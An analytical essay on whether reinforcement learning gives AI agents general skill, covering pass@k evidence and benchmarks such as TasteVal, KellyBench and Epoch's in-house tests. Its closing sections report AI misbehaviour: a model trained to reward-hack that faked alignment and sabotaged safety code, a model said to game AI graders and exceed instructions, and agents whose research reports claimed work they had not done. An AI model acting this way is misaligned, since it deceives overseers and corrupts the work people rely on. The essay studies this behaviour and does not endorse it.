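In 2025, the founders of Mechanize predicted that RL training across thousands of varied environments would produce agents that adapt to new tasks much as GPT-3 did. Earlier language models usually needed separate fine-tuning for each task, while GPT-3, trained on far more text, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Erdil and colleagues add that the quality of tasks matters more than their number, since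 cheap generated tasks each cover a narrower range of work. They expect future tasks to include running a mock online business and managing a data center under realistic loads.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' argument before disputing it. They argue that training is extremely inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and that has improved as developers have done more RL. If a context window could hold six months of experience in a job, the model might never need to update its weights to become good at the job.

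The best evidence for this view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9% and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps and older models did not, so comparing their scores exaggerates the improvement. Still, Astra can evidently learn unfamiliar rules during an episode. The games are much smaller than a real job, though, and OpenAI could have trained on similar ones.

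Anthropic has made a rare statement about what one of its models was not trained on. According to its announcement, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement is consistent with general skill, but Anthropic ruled out explicit training only on those particular tasks and may have trained the model on related ones.

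### The case for learning on the job

Patel's grindability argument implies that agents will stay weak wherever developers can't rerun a task thousands of times, as in politics or building a company. He estimates that models learn from examples during training a millionth as efficiently as a person does.

Deployed agents get experience of work that can't be rerun, but they lose it when the session ends. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model, although only deployment shows what organizations need and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. He also doubts that ever-longer contexts can solve the problem, because a model's cache keeps growing, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply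 it elsewhere.

Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as evidence that RL generalizes only to a limited extent. Amodei said that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel infers that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of the context rather than the length of the task.

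The two views make different predictions about work that developers can't simulate well. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This is an impressive start on one of the tasks Patel considers out of reach for current training. But the work so far tests research and planning, and the hard part of Patel's example is learning from customers who don't buy.

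### The case that pretraining supplied the abilities

A third view is that RL mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already had. The experiment that improved mathematics scores by training only 13 parameters fits this view, since so few parameters can store little new knowledge.

Researchers test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task on which each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

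pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, the measure is the ordinary success rate. With a large k, it approaches the share of tasks that the model can solve at all. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and training makes one easier for the model while making the other impossible:

| | Success on task A | Success on task B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
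|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 57% | almost 100% |
| After training | 40% | 0% | 20% | 49% | 50% |

The ordinary success rate doubles, but the trained model can solve only half as many tasks.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

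Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, looked for the same effect in tasks with several turns. They trained four small models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku. The table shows success rates before and after ordinary RL, in percent:

| Model | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
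| Llama 3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |

On FrozenLake, pass@1 rose and pass@8 fell for every model. On Sokoban, pass@8 rose for the two smallest models and barely changed for the largest. Training failed on Sudoku. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve any puzzles before training, and its pass@1 fell from 1.6% to zero and its pass@8 from 11.3% to zero.

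On ALFWorld and WebShop, by contrast, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the observations are to the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Each square of a Sokoban board can hold one of seven symbols, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 7, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's was 163.9. ALFWorld describes its rooms in ordinary English, which the model predicts much better.

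### Results that point the other way

If unfamiliar observations cause the narrowing, teaching the model about the environment first should prevent it. Chen and colleagues had each model play the games while describing the current state and predicting the next one. They then replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true states and fine-tuned the model on the corrected records before starting RL. They also added the coordinates of important objects to the observations.

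For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@8 reached 69.5% on Sokoban, 75.0% on FrozenLake and 94.9% on Sudoku, all well above the untrained model. The Llama model had solved no Sudoku puzzles in eight attempts before training and solved all of them afterwards. The fine-tuning and the extra coordinates contributed to these gains along with RL. Still, the result shows that pretraining had not fixed the limit on what these models could learn, and that the narrowing depends on how the developer trains them.

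Even without this preparation, RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a varied set of problems for more than 2,000 updates. The trained model solved some reasoning tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt. The *h1* experiments with chained mathematics problems also produced gains that persisted at high values of k.

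The number of attempts per task, k, affects all of these conclusions. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, so eight failures don't show that it can't solve the task. With thousands of attempts, a model may guess the right answer if it is a short number.

On long tasks, it is hard to tell whether training created an ability or brought out one the agent already had. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. On a task with 2,000 independent steps, its chance of success rises from about 2 in a billion to 14%. Before training, the agent could already do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that it could complete the task. Large gains like CANOPY's may come mainly from this kind of reliability. Reliability is most of what a user wants from a long-running agent, but it doesn't show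 that the agent can handle unfamiliar kinds of steps.

Outsiders can't run this comparison on the leading closed models, because the companies don't release the pre-RL versions. Outsiders therefore have to judge the strongest agents by testing the finished models on difficult work.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles. Its staff grade the results as they would a colleague's work, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in the October round.

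*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in that round. They did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's visual style and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A generally capable agent should have noticed that mistake, since so many empty answers are a reason to check the setup.

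In November, Hong again found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A model can therefore outscore other models on standard benchmarks and still fall short in practical work.

No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test shows which parts of one organization's work still need people, but it can't separate general skill from training on similar tasks. Epoch's tasks are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but similar research and office tasks probably are. If a model improved, its score would look the same whether its developer had bought more of those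 similar tasks or its judgment had got better.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly tests part of general agency, namely deciding what to try next and what to conclude from the result. The researchers wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data, and have kept them secret. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, carries them out. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The researchers also recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

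The main measure is the compute multiplier, the ratio of the expert's computing time to the model's for reaching the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models have therefore improved much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at improving on it.

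The transcripts contain evidence about persistence and self-correction. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after 30 GPU-hours in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless the code was broken.

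Jaffe and Sherburn then had Fable 5.0 check 540 of the models' chosen solutions against the research literature. It found every component there, although some solutions combined or modified known methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't show that the models did worse than the experts.

The models also relied heavily on having a score to aim for. When the researchers withheld the scoring method and validation data on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the human experts had not worked under the same restriction. Opus 5.0 often took the sensible step of building its own test from public data, as a guess at what the hidden set contained.

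TasteVal's answers are secret, so models can't have memorized them, but AI companies want to automate machine learning experiments and can easily have models practice them. TasteVal therefore shows that models can design good experiments in a familiar field, without showing how they acquired the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may be a byproduct of general improvement, but they don't know what the companies trained on.

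Research judgment is harder to measure when there is no automatic score. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels only 77% of the time. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the view that models are strongest where feedback is plentiful, though the reason may instead be that choosing a question is harder than answering one.

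### KellyBench

In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an episode is a whole season of betting on English Premier League football. The agent gets historical data and bookmakers' odds, builds a model to predict results, and places bets on each of about 120 matchdays. After each matchday, it receives the results and can revise its approach. An episode takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the agent's money, which encourages steady growth and severely punishes ruin. The stake that maximizes this growth is

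share of money to stake = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. Small errors in p can be expensive. If a bet pays even money and the agent thinks it will win 55% of the time, the formula gives a stake of 10%. If the true chance is 50%, one win and one loss leave the agent with 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of its money. After 60 wins and 60 losses it has 55% left.

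Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs made a profit. Agents often kept to a failing strategy, and they didn't allow enough for errors in their own predictions. Experts from betting funds helped write a 52-point rubric for judging the strategies, and the top model on it, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 26.5%. Giving it research papers on sports betting or running it in Claude Code didn't help.

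Losing to bookmakers is weak evidence of poor agency by itself, since the odds include a margin of about 5.3% and most people lose too. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet a penny each time would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, or about 0.5%, and would have beaten every model's average. The agents failed partly because they didn't recognize that they had no advantage and should stop risking money.

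KellyBench is closer than most benchmarks to the conditions that Patel describes, because the agent can't replay a matchday and teams change during the season. It's still poor at separating general skill from coverage. A low score shows that these models lacked the necessary skill, whatever they had trained on, but a high score could come from practice on the three earlier seasons that the benchmark supplies for training. The models date from early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

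### Time horizons in different kinds of work

If agency were fully general, an agent's time horizon might be similar in every field. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and mathematics, though they were growing at a similar rate. Computer use has since improved greatly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer use benchmark with tasks that take about 40 minutes each. This improvement came as developers learned to generate copies of applications for training, which supports Patel's view that agents were mainly held back by a lack of practice, but better general skill could also have produced it.

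Agents can already work on a software goal for days. Hindustan Times describes an Anthropic experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built an operating system that boots on a laptop. So task length alone is no longer the main barrier in a field where an agent can test its work as it goes.

Outside software, success rates are lower but rising. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on agentic tasks in 11 professional fields, and the best model scores 12%. Agents that do well in software therefore still fail at most of this work. The rise in freelance scores can't show whether agents' general skill improved or companies began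 training on more kinds of project.

Success rates in different fields also depend on task difficulty as well as agency. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Agents have probably had the most practice at coding, yet one kind of coding has the lowest of these rates. Writing code for a complicated production system is presumably harder than monitoring a training run.

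A more informative test would compare two copies of the same model. The developer would leave a whole field out of one copy's training, replace it with an equal amount of other varied work, and then give both copies long tasks in that field. If the copy without practice in the field did nearly as well as the other, varied training would have produced general skill. Only AI companies could run this experiment.

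### Do dispositions spread further than skills?

Training can also change a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to use its abilities. A tendency to cheat could spread to new fields more easily than a skill, because it requires little knowledge of them. For example, an agent that learns to repair date libraries doesn't learn about contracts in the process, but if it also learns to please the grader, it can try to do that on contract work or any other task.

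Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of such spread in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and reason about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

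The researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model about the tricks, so the 12% is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. The model seems to have generalized more from what the cheating implied about its role than from the cheating itself.

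Good behavior generalized less reliably. When the researchers applied standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Dispositions can therefore be narrow too, and good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will behave during a long task.

Evidence about current models is mixed. In TasteVal, an AI auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and people checked its findings. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to their careful design of the prompts and tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as skilled at producing what an AI grader will like and prone to exceeding its instructions. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect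 if training against AI graders had shaped the model's habits outside training.

Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems in a Carnegie Mellon University study, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. Some also gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-ranked system, which is a reason to distrust the ranking. Human scientists agreed with its quality assessments about two thirds of the time.

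The false reports could come from a learned habit of making work look complete, or from difficulty keeping track of what happened over a long session. A developer could distinguish these by showing the agent its logs and asking whether it had done each step. If it answers correctly but still writes the false claim in its report, the problem is the learned habit.
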